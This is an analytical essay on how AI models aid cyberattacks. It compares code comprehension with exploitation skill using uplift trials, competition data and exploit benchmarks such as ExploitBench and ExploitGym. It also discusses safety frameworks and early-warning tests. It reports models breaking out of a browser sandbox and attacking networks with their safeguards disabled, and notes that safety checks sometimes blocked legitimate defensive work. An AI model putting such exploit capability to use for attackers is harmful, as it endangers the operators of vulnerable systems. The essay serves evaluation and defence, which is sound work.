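Disappointing results from uplift trials can also go out of date if the models gave bad advice and newer ones give better advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed transcripts from a 2025 biology trial in which AI had done little for novices. One explanation was that laboratory work depends on skills people can only learn by hand, but the transcripts showed that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate.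 RAND's participants used models about as old as those in the biology trial.

Sperisen and colleagues warn that capture-the-flag challenges may soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish between the best models. The targets in these challenges are passive, whereas a company's security staff might notice an attack and stop it. Tests of attack alone also leave out the help that defenders can get from AI.

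AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had stronger security controls than the one AISI used in April, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may do worse.

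### Expert teams

RAND's trial deliberately left out expert researchers, so it can't show how much AI helps the people most able to find and exploit new flaws. Competition data include some very skilled teams, but they are weaker evidence because the teams chose whether to use AI.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not use AI. The teams had 72 hours in November 2025 to attempt 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams overall, but 1.69 times among the top 5%. Their speed advantage was larger among the top 5%, where they were about 4.1 times as fast, compared with about 1.4 times overall. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

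Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by taking the ratio of AI to human-only solve rates for each challenge and averaging the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved. Suppose half of each group solves one challenge, while 5% of AI teams and 1% of human-only teams solve another. The ratios are 1 and 5, so the average is 3, even though the AI teams' overall solve rate is only 8% higher. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

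The speed figures have the same problem as RAND's, because Hack The Box timed only the teams that solved each challenge. The elite figure may also rest on very few teams. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, it compared six AI teams with 48 human-only teams. Those six may have been unusually good at security, using agents, or both.

IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) presents the figures 1.4 and 4.1 as numbers of tasks completed, but Hack The Box's briefing gives them as measures of speed. The article also reports that weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

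Across all teams in Hack The Box's data, AI teams had their largest advantage in secure coding, where their solve rate was 5.15 times that of human-only teams. Among elite teams, the ratio for reverse engineering was 2.17, somewhat above the 1.69 for all categories together. If AI helped mainly by making programs easier to understand, one might expect its largest advantage to be in reverse engineering. These figures are only a weak test of that idea, because the categories may have differed in difficulty and secure coding also requires people to understand code.

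Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* adds data from the company's 2026 competition for corporate security teams. Agents had their own accounts on 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100. The company notes that this does not prove the agents caused the better results, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner. The agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, which excludes any AI help people got while using their own accounts.

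The same brief reports that the median solution came 827 minutes into the 2026 event and 1,564 minutes into the 2024 event. These times are measured from the start of the competition, not from when a team opened a challenge. A team can therefore improve its times by working on several challenges at once, or in a different order, without understanding any program faster. The challenges and the competitors also changed between the events.

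Project Glasswing provides data from companies rather than competitions. Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Anthropic chose the firms, and the Chinese firms had other AI models, so this is not a randomised comparison of AI with no AI. The study also doesn't measure how well the firms' staff understood their code. Mosk describes a model that reads the code, tests possible failure points, and returns a working exploit with little human guidance.

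Mosk also counted how many of the disclosed flaws attackers exploited. That number did not change, although the firms disclosed far more flaws. The share exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but much of that fall comes from dividing a similar number of exploited flaws by a larger total. Defenders had the stronger model, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many more attacks would succeed if attackers had it too.

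## Separating understanding from exploitation in tests of models

To break into a practice system from scratch, as in RAND's follow-up, an agent has to read the target, find a weakness and build something that exploits it. A success doesn't show which of these it does well. Researchers can remove the need to find the weakness by telling the model where it is. They pick a flaw that the developers have already fixed, give the model the old version of the program and a description of the flaw, and score only what it builds from there.

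This removes most of the work of finding the flaw, but the model still has to understand how the surrounding code behaves. A low score could mean that the model is bad at building exploits, or that it never understood the code well enough to build one.

### Scoring what a model builds from a known flaw

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model received V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It then had 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one use of a tool. V8's own defences stayed on, including a sandbox, which is a barrier meant to contain the damage when something inside the engine goes wrong.

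An automatic checker, rather than a person or another model, tested for 16 capabilities in five tiers. For each model, the table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Limited control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
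| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Full control" means running code of the attacker's choice inside the engine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the same results, that Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of the 41 flaws in at least one of two versions of the test. It did so on 16 in the second version, in which the software reminded models to keep going or to wrap up. GPT-5.5 gained full control of one target when it ran in OpenAI's own coding agent, though Cheng and colleagues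 report two.

Cheng and colleagues also write that all the models could reach or trigger the flaws. Each of the nine reached the flawed code for at least 38 of the 41 flaws, but this shows little, because the patch shows which lines to look at. Triggering the flaws was much harder for some models than for others. The count of triggered flaws may be too low for every model, because the checks mainly detect crashes, and some of the flaws rarely cause one.

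Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview as having no boundary inside the ladder of capabilities, but they base this only on the 21 flaws where it had already got past the sandbox. Across all 41 flaws, it gained limited control on 35 but got past the sandbox on only 21. This was its largest drop between steps, and the public models had their largest drop at the same step.

Mythos Preview also did better than GPT-5.5 well before that point. Assuming that a model that passed one stage had passed the earlier ones, Mythos Preview triggered 90% of the flaws it reached, compared with 66% for GPT-5.5. It turned 95% of the triggered flaws into limited control, compared with 48%, and got past the sandbox on 60% of those, compared with 15%. The last gap is the largest as a ratio, about four to one, but GPT-5.5's 15% is only two flaws out of 13. If the two models had understood the engine equally well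 and differed only in their skill at building exploits, the gap at the first step might have been smaller.

The second test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), is larger. It contains 898 patched flaws: 520 from 161 ordinary software projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Models received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. They had two hours, with the target's standard defences turned off. To succeed, a model had to retrieve hidden text that only an attacker could reach, and a second model had to agree that the first had used the intended flaw.

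| Model | Successes using the intended flaw | Successes using any flaw | Intended-flaw successes that survived with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The highest possible score was below 898, because some of these flaws can't be exploited. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark's developers estimate that 60–70% can be. If 65% are exploitable, Mythos Preview exploited about 27% of those, compared with 17% of all the flaws.

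Anthropic itself carried out the runs that compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 (157 against 15). Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts. Only Anthropic's agent judged these runs, and when Wang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgments on 58 runs, they found that it had wrongly accepted two. These limitations could not plausibly explain a tenfold gap.

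Giving a model a flaw also doesn't fully stop it from finding others. GPT-5.5 got in by a different route 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. Most often, the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it had been given. Sometimes it decided the given flaw was useless and looked for another. Gilmore's programmers also noticed bugs while still trying to understand the code, so the stages of an attack may be as hard to separate for agents as for people.

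Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with the models' safeguards off. When they turned OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The scores therefore measure what the models could do without safeguards, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Both tests also leave out much of what a real attacker must do, such as avoiding detection and coping with a target whose exact version is unknown.

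### Finding flaws without exploiting them

Carlini used Opus 4.6 to find the 500 high-severity vulnerabilities mentioned in Ptacek's essay. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that it also found 112 bugs in Mozilla's Firefox browser, all of them real. But it turned vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more.

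These figures count attempts rather than vulnerabilities, so a few easily exploited vulnerabilities could account for most of the 181. Because Carlini and colleagues don't give the number of attempts Mythos Preview made, the two counts can't be turned into success rates. The experiment also used a stand-in for part of the browser, without the sandbox and other defences that protect real users. Still, Opus 4.6 was attacking vulnerabilities it had found itself, so whatever understanding it needed to find them was not enough to exploit them.

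In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to find flaws as well as exploit them. They made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the worst crash they caused on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused a few hundred crashes at most, nearly all in the two lowest grades, with one each in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades, two to four times as many, depending on how one adds up the older models' crashes. It also took full control of ten targets, while the older models took control of none. Mythos Preview was better at both finding and exploiting flaws, but it improved more at exploiting them.

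Epoch AI came to a similar view after reviewing the public evidence. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from three to 13 months. Epoch AI thought the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear. Firms and other organisations reported a far larger number of serious vulnerabilities after April 2026, but they had also started spending much more on looking for them. On curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

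Epoch AI points out that skill at exploitation also helps a model find flaws, because building a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. Some apparent gains in detection may therefore come from better checking of suspected flaws.

Tests outside Anthropic found the same gap. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open-weight model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not gain full control on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that on its hardest tasks the model did relevant vulnerability research but never carried it through to a confirmed effect.

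Kimi K3 is also one of the three models that understood the network server and the encrypted file manager as well as the best people in Doria and colleagues' study. This is a rare case where the same model has scores for both understanding and exploitation, and the first is at the top of the scale while the second is at the bottom. But the two tests also differ in the size of the programs. The server and the file manager are tiny, while an engine like V8 has millions of lines of code. Kimi K3 might understand small programs perfectly and large ones badly, in which case its failure to exploit V8 would be weak evidence that exploitation is a separate skill.

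### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, exploitation is a distinct ability that models acquired later. Recognising unsafe code is a different job from planning the many steps that turn a flaw in it into control of the machine, and human specialists treat the two as separate. Opus 4.6 could do the first but hardly ever the second. If this reading is right, most of what Mythos Preview added to attack capability in April 2026 was not understanding, and the share claim is wrong, at least for agents working alone.

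On the other reading, exploiting a flaw takes a deeper understanding of the code than finding it does. A model can often spot a flaw by its resemblance to known flaws, without knowing much about the rest of the program. To exploit it, the model has to predict exactly what the program will do in a state that its developers never intended. This fits Wyrich's point that comprehension comes in degrees and that different tasks require different pictures of the code. Opus 4.6 may have understood the Firefox code well enough to spot flaws, but not well enough to predict what the program would do once they were triggered.

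Lee and Brumley's results give this second reading some support. The public models did best on one family of flaws, in which the relevant code is compact and a model can follow it from end to end. They did worst on flaws that required tracking several interacting parts of the engine and the order in which they ran, which seems like a difficulty with comprehension. Mythos Preview succeeded on both kinds. But the compact family is also better documented, so the public models may have done better there by relying on published methods, rather than because the code was easier to follow.

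*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (September 2026) comes closer to an experiment on the question. It compares agents that received only a description of a flaw and its patch with agents that also received a working example that triggered the flaw. Agents without the example succeeded in 37 of 495 attempts (7.5%), and agents with it succeeded in 113 of 495 (22.8%). Success meant gaining a specific kind of control over the core of an operating system, not taking over the whole machine.

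Giving agents an example of how to trigger the flaw tripled the number of successes, which suggests that many had failed because they hadn't worked this out for themselves. That is at least partly a failure of understanding. But 382 attempts failed even with the example. Those agents may have lacked skill at exploitation or failed to understand something the example didn't show. The example may also have helped by giving agents code to adapt, which would have reduced how much they needed to understand.

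A sudden jump needs no special explanation under either reading, because gradual improvement can produce one. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 65% of the time will complete about 1% of its exploits. At 90% per step, it will complete about 35%. Someone who looked only at finished exploits would see an ability appear from almost nothing, although the model had only become somewhat more reliable at things it could already do. Finding a flaw usually takes fewer steps that must all succeed, so the same improvement would show up there earlier and more gradually. The steps in a real exploit differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, but the calculation shows how exploitation can appear later than flaw-finding without being a separate ability.

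Test results also depend on persistence, which is distinct from both understanding and skill at exploitation. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task and succeeded seven times, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and succeeded 15 times. Mythos Preview averaged 102 minutes. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour.

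Even persistence is hard to separate from comprehension, because a model may give up after wrongly judging a flaw harmless. In ExploitBench, reminders raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained limited control from 13 to 22. The reminders contained no information about the target, so GPT-5.5 already had what it needed for the nine additional flaws and hadn't used it, unless it was luckier the second time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to eight, partly because technical errors ended more of its runs.

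Lee and Brumley argue that the public models were limited by reasoning rather than effort. Their better evidence is that failed attempts stopped at widely varying points instead of clustering at the 300-turn limit. They also say that each stage took about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own figures contradict this. Mythos Preview first reached the flawed code after 63 turns on average, gained limited control after 139 and got past the sandbox after 206. These averages cover different sets of attempts, since fewer reached the later stages, but they don't suggest a tenfold increase.

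A model might also succeed by remembering, because all the flaws in these tests are public and people have written about some of them at length. Carlini and colleagues saw Mythos Preview refer to published walkthroughs in a few cases when they asked it to exploit known flaws. ExploitBench's checker changes details of the target between runs, so a memorised answer with fixed values fails, though a model could still remember the general approach. The checker gave 429 submissions no credit because they relied on fixed values.

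Mythos Preview is unlikely to have exploited at least one of the flaws from memory. It carried out a plan that Lee had privately discussed with the person who wrote the original exploit, and that they had dismissed as too complex. This is also relevant to the objection to Ptacek that agents might never rediscover what the best researchers know but haven't written down. This case shows that they sometimes can, though not how often they will.

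Scores for comprehension and exploitation on the same targets would help to choose between the two readings, but neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym requires the model to explain the program. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (August 2026) reports a test of comprehension on compiled programs of realistic size, and concludes that strong security skills with source code did not yet carry over to compiled programs. Both exploitation benchmarks supply the source code, so a model could do well on them and still struggle to understand the compiled programs that many attackers face. A single score for understanding may therefore be as misleading as a single score for hacking.

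If the second reading is right, the share claim holds only in a weaker form. The understanding is the model's, and it is much more exact than anything the checklists and quizzes in the earlier experiments measured. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The engineers' own understanding of the target played little part in this result.

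### Whether general training is enough

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these abilities, which they attribute to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If this is true, any model that becomes good enough at programming seems likely to learn exploitation without specialised training.

The statement doesn't settle which reading is right, though. Better "code" and "reasoning" could mean better comprehension, better planning of exploits, or both, and "autonomy" is closer to persistence. Anthropic published no experiment that improved one of the three without changing the others. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out that the model learned about exploits from general training data. A large part of the world's public code and text will include exploits, descriptions of flaws and security patches, even if nobody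 chose them for that purpose. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview built its exploits mostly from well-understood techniques, which it must have learned somewhere.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, to limit misuse of a model that anyone can download. Moonshot then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the model with a version trained without the cuts. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, released in October 2026, as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training.

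| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes some of the test conditions. The flaws had recently been disclosed, the target's defences were on, and the model had the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task.

The released model kept 48 of the 57 percentage points that the uncut version had gained over Kimi K3. This appears to strongly support Anthropic's statement, since it suggests that most of the improvement didn't depend on the material Moonshot removed, but the result has several other possible explanations.

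The test may be too small to show much about the effect of the cuts. The four scores equal 19, 18, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21, so the test probably had 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it had 21, the model completed two fewer tasks with the cuts. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time even if the cuts had no effect, and the data are also compatible with a much larger effect. The improvement from seven tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

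The test may also have been too easy for the best models. The uncut version already solved nearly every task, which left little room to measure what the extra material added. The cuts look more important when counted by failures, since the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts per task would also hide some of the effect, because a model that had become less reliable could still succeed on one of them.

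Moonshot may have removed the material too late in training, or not removed enough of it. According to Maier, the cuts applied to the middle stage of training and to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. The model could have learned about exploits earlier, from the general text used at the start of training. Kimi K3 had already solved a third of the tasks, and more practice at long programming jobs may have taught its successor to use knowledge it already had. The general coding tasks that Moonshot kept may also include a lot of work on bugs and crashes, which a filter for cyberattacks would not catch.

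Maier writes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but also that Moonshot traced the ability partly to security tasks in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train for exploitation, but its training may likewise have included security tasks that it did not regard as training in hacking. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic has not published a comparison like Moonshot's.

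Training data could also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploitation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Safeguards on the strongest models block most requests for exploits, as Wang and colleagues saw with GPT-5.5, but allow requests to explain code. A model trained on those answers would tend to become good at explaining programs well before it became good at attacking them. The gap would then reflect which requests the stronger models answered, and would not be evidence that exploitation is harder than understanding or different from it.

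Moonshot's figures also leave the central question open because the company published no test of how well the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro understand unfamiliar code. On its internal test of long programming tasks, the released model scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for Kimi K3. That gain of about five points accompanied a 48-point gain in exploitation. The scales aren't comparable, and small improvements in reliability can add up over a long exploit. Still, the programming score alone would have given little reason to expect the gain in exploitation.

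## Using comprehension results as an early warning

Faster understanding could be worth measuring even if it is not the main way AI helps attackers, provided that it appears before gains in attack capability. An ability that appears before a dangerous one and helps to predict it is called a precursor. A precursor is useful if it appears early enough for someone to act, predicts the dangerous ability reliably, and raises few false alarms.

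### How much notice people need

An AI company may need only a few weeks of warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. OpenAI paused some work on Astra, tightened security and released the model 27 days later. The hospitals and regional banks in Ptacek's essay would need much longer because they have many devices that are hard to patch.

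The published comprehension studies gave neither group any useful notice:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 scores 27% on capture-the-flag challenges |
| September 2025 to January 2026 | RAND runs its trial of people using chatbots |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scores 76% on capture-the-flag challenges |
| Early 2026 | Basque and colleagues publish their reverse engineering experiment |
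| February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as "High" risk for hacking |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| May 2026 | RAND publishes its trial |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical", its highest level |
| October 2026 | Doria and colleagues publish their comparison of agents and people |

Basque and colleagues found no significant gain for experts who used models from 2024 and 2025. Anyone who took this to mean that AI added little to expert capability would have been reassured shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. RAND's trial measured attacks rather than comprehension, but its results were also out of date. By the time Aguirre and colleagues published them, agents that could solve all the trial's challenges had been on sale to the public for at least a month.

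Much of this delay comes from recruiting people and publishing papers. Testing agents is quicker. The best models in Doria and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes per program, so a company could run such a test before releasing a model. Comparing when each ability appeared is therefore fairer than comparing when the results were published.

Kimi K3 may be a case where comprehension improved before skill at exploitation. It scored as well as the best people at understanding two small programs, but did badly when government testers measured its skill at exploitation in July 2026. Its successor, released in October, did much better at exploitation in a test run by its developer, Moonshot. Three months might be enough notice for some defenders, but nobody had published Kimi K3's comprehension scores in July. The two models also took different exploitation tests, and they belong to a single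 family.

Capture-the-flag scores provided better warning. In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported the jump from 27% to 76%, two months before OpenAI first treated a model as High. OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might reach that level. Capture-the-flag challenges require exploiting flaws as well as understanding programs, so they are closer to the dangerous ability than a comprehension test is. They should therefore predict it better, but they also tend to leave less time between the warning and the danger.

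### Prediction and false alarms

Comprehension scores are no use as an early warning once they have stopped rising. The three best models in Doria and colleagues' study all scored close to the maximum, so we can learn little from their scores about which was closest to being dangerous. The larger programs used by Spence and colleagues left more room for scores to rise, but Astra's successors may soon solve those too.

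To estimate how often a comprehension test raises false alarms, researchers would need comprehension and exploitation scores for many models, including models that understood code well and never became dangerous. No such dataset seems to exist. Suppose that 4 of 20 new models lead to a dangerous ability within six months. If the test raises an alarm for 3 of those 4 and 8 of the other 16, only 3 of its 11 alarms are correct.

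Nearly every AI company wants its models to explain code well, so comprehension scores will probably rise for most new models. If every rise is treated as a warning and few of those models become dangerous, most warnings will be false. If nearly all of them become dangerous, the warnings will usually be right but will add little to the general observation that models are improving.

Even a measure that predicts exploitation scores may not predict real attacks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and teams that track attackers build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. With enough cases, researchers could use the database to check which test results came before a rise in attacks.

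### What the companies' safety frameworks count

Several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish frameworks that set out which abilities require stronger safeguards. These three treat hacking differently, and none uses a person's understanding of code as a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

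Neither definition mentions expert time. If scarce expert attention is a bottleneck, as Ptacek argues, a large enough speed-up in understanding could arguably count towards High. In practice, OpenAI has relied on other evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model was Critical, citing a perfect score on ExploitBench and working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen ExploitBench's flaws in training, so it also tested the model on 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

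OpenAI counts time saved when it assesses whether AI is speeding up AI research. In that area, one sign of Critical capability is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an agent that does research better than any human scientist. It sets no leading indicator for hacking. This may change, since OpenAI promised a revised framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

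The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Anthropic still acts on a model's hacking ability, and withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of it.

The research threshold is met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily do that. Similarly, halving the time experts spend reading code would not necessarily double the number of successful attacks.

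Google DeepMind has come closest to counting expert time. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that could help reduce the overall cost or resources of high-impact cyberattacks, including expert time, by a factor of ten or more. By Amdahl's law, however, faster understanding alone could meet this threshold only if understanding made up at least 90% of the original cost. The September 2025 version replaced the tenfold cut with a judgment about whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale.

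Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its main ones, so it has time to respond before a model becomes dangerous. A comprehension test could in principle serve as one of these alerts, but the company has used hacking challenges instead.

### Measuring the expensive stages of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, proposes a way to decide which abilities to test. The researchers grouped more than 12,000 real cases of attackers trying to use AI into seven typical patterns of attack. They then broke each pattern into stages and identified those that usually take attackers the most time, money or skill. The tests should show how far AI reduces the time, money or skill needed for those stages.

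The time AI saves on an attack depends on how long each stage takes as well as how much AI speeds it up, so a tester who measures only the speed-ups can misjudge which one matters most. Suppose an attack takes 200 hours: 30 to understand the program, 20 to find a flaw, 100 to build the exploit and 50 to carry out the operation. If AI makes understanding ten times as fast, the attack takes 173 hours, a saving of about 14%. If AI instead makes building the exploit only twice as fast, the attack takes 150 hours, a saving of 25%.

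RAND reached a similar view after its trial. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring key bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This differs slightly from measuring how much effort each stage takes. A stage may take an expert ten minutes and still stop every novice, so help with it would save experts almost no time but could allow many more people to attack.

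Whether comprehension deserves this attention depends on the attacker. It could be the main obstacle for someone studying an unfamiliar router with no source code, but irrelevant to someone using a stolen password. Once AI makes code easy to understand, testers have to look instead at whichever stage of an attack now takes the most effort.

### Why defenders need the same ability

The main objection to using comprehension as a warning sign is that everyone who works with code needs it. A developer fixing a bug, a defender checking a patch and an attacker looking for a way in may all ask a model the same question about the same function. A rise in comprehension scores is therefore weak evidence of whether harm will go up or down. Restricting code explanation would also seriously hinder developers, who rely on understanding code and vastly outnumber attackers.

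Even narrower restrictions interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop defensive work, and even tasks with no obvious connection to security. A filter on code explanation would have much less evidence of misuse to work with, because a request to explain a function looks the same whoever sends it. Attackers could also switch to an open-weight model.

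Exploitation is useful to defenders as well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that the abilities that make models dangerous also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. But the objection is stronger for comprehension, because an explanation of code has many more uses outside security than a working exploit does.

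A warning doesn't have to lead to a restriction. Defenders can respond by patching sooner, and AI companies can give them early access to a model's strongest hacking abilities while leaving code explanation open to everyone. Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. In October, the company moved to three tiers of access that let approved security professionals use its most capable models with fewer requests blocked. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the current period a "defender's window", in which defenders have an advantage that may not last.

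Both companies introduced staged access because of what their models could exploit, not how well the models explained code. Comprehension results could still help identify which software is about to lose the protection of being hard to read. In the tests by Spence and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on compiled programs than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives people who rely on obscure software shipped without source code a reason to check it sooner. They would need the warning even if nobody had yet shown that a model could reliably exploit such software.

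False alarms would do less harm under this approach than under a ban on code explanation, but they would still do some. Defenders already have more patches than they can easily handle. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Patching can also break things, and CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) mentions US outages that appear to be partly due to widespread patching of flaws found by AI. If an alarm went off for every new model, it would soon stop helping these teams decide what to fix first.

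### Attacks that need little reading of code

A comprehension test might also miss the attacks that are increasing. On 24 November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop, the attackers combined cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. This software directs a model through an attack and lets it try, in quick succession, everything a target has exposed to the internet. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but none was novel. They used known weaknesses, most of which the victims could have fixed earlier.

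Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the officials as saying that the tools offer no new capability to a typical attacker, but also that they provide "an uplift in capability". Both can be true if the tools let attackers do more of what they could already do. The officials say AI can find some weaknesses in minutes, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface between programs. An attacker who finds a working key doesn't need to read the program it unlocks.

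CrowdStrike, a security company, described a case that required slightly more understanding. An attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how to examine the target. Within 90 minutes, the agent found and exploited a common web flaw. It had to interpret the website's responses, but nothing in CyberScoop's account suggests that anyone read the site's source code or that the attacker learned how the site worked. A study of how much faster experts understand code with AI would have given no warning of this attack.

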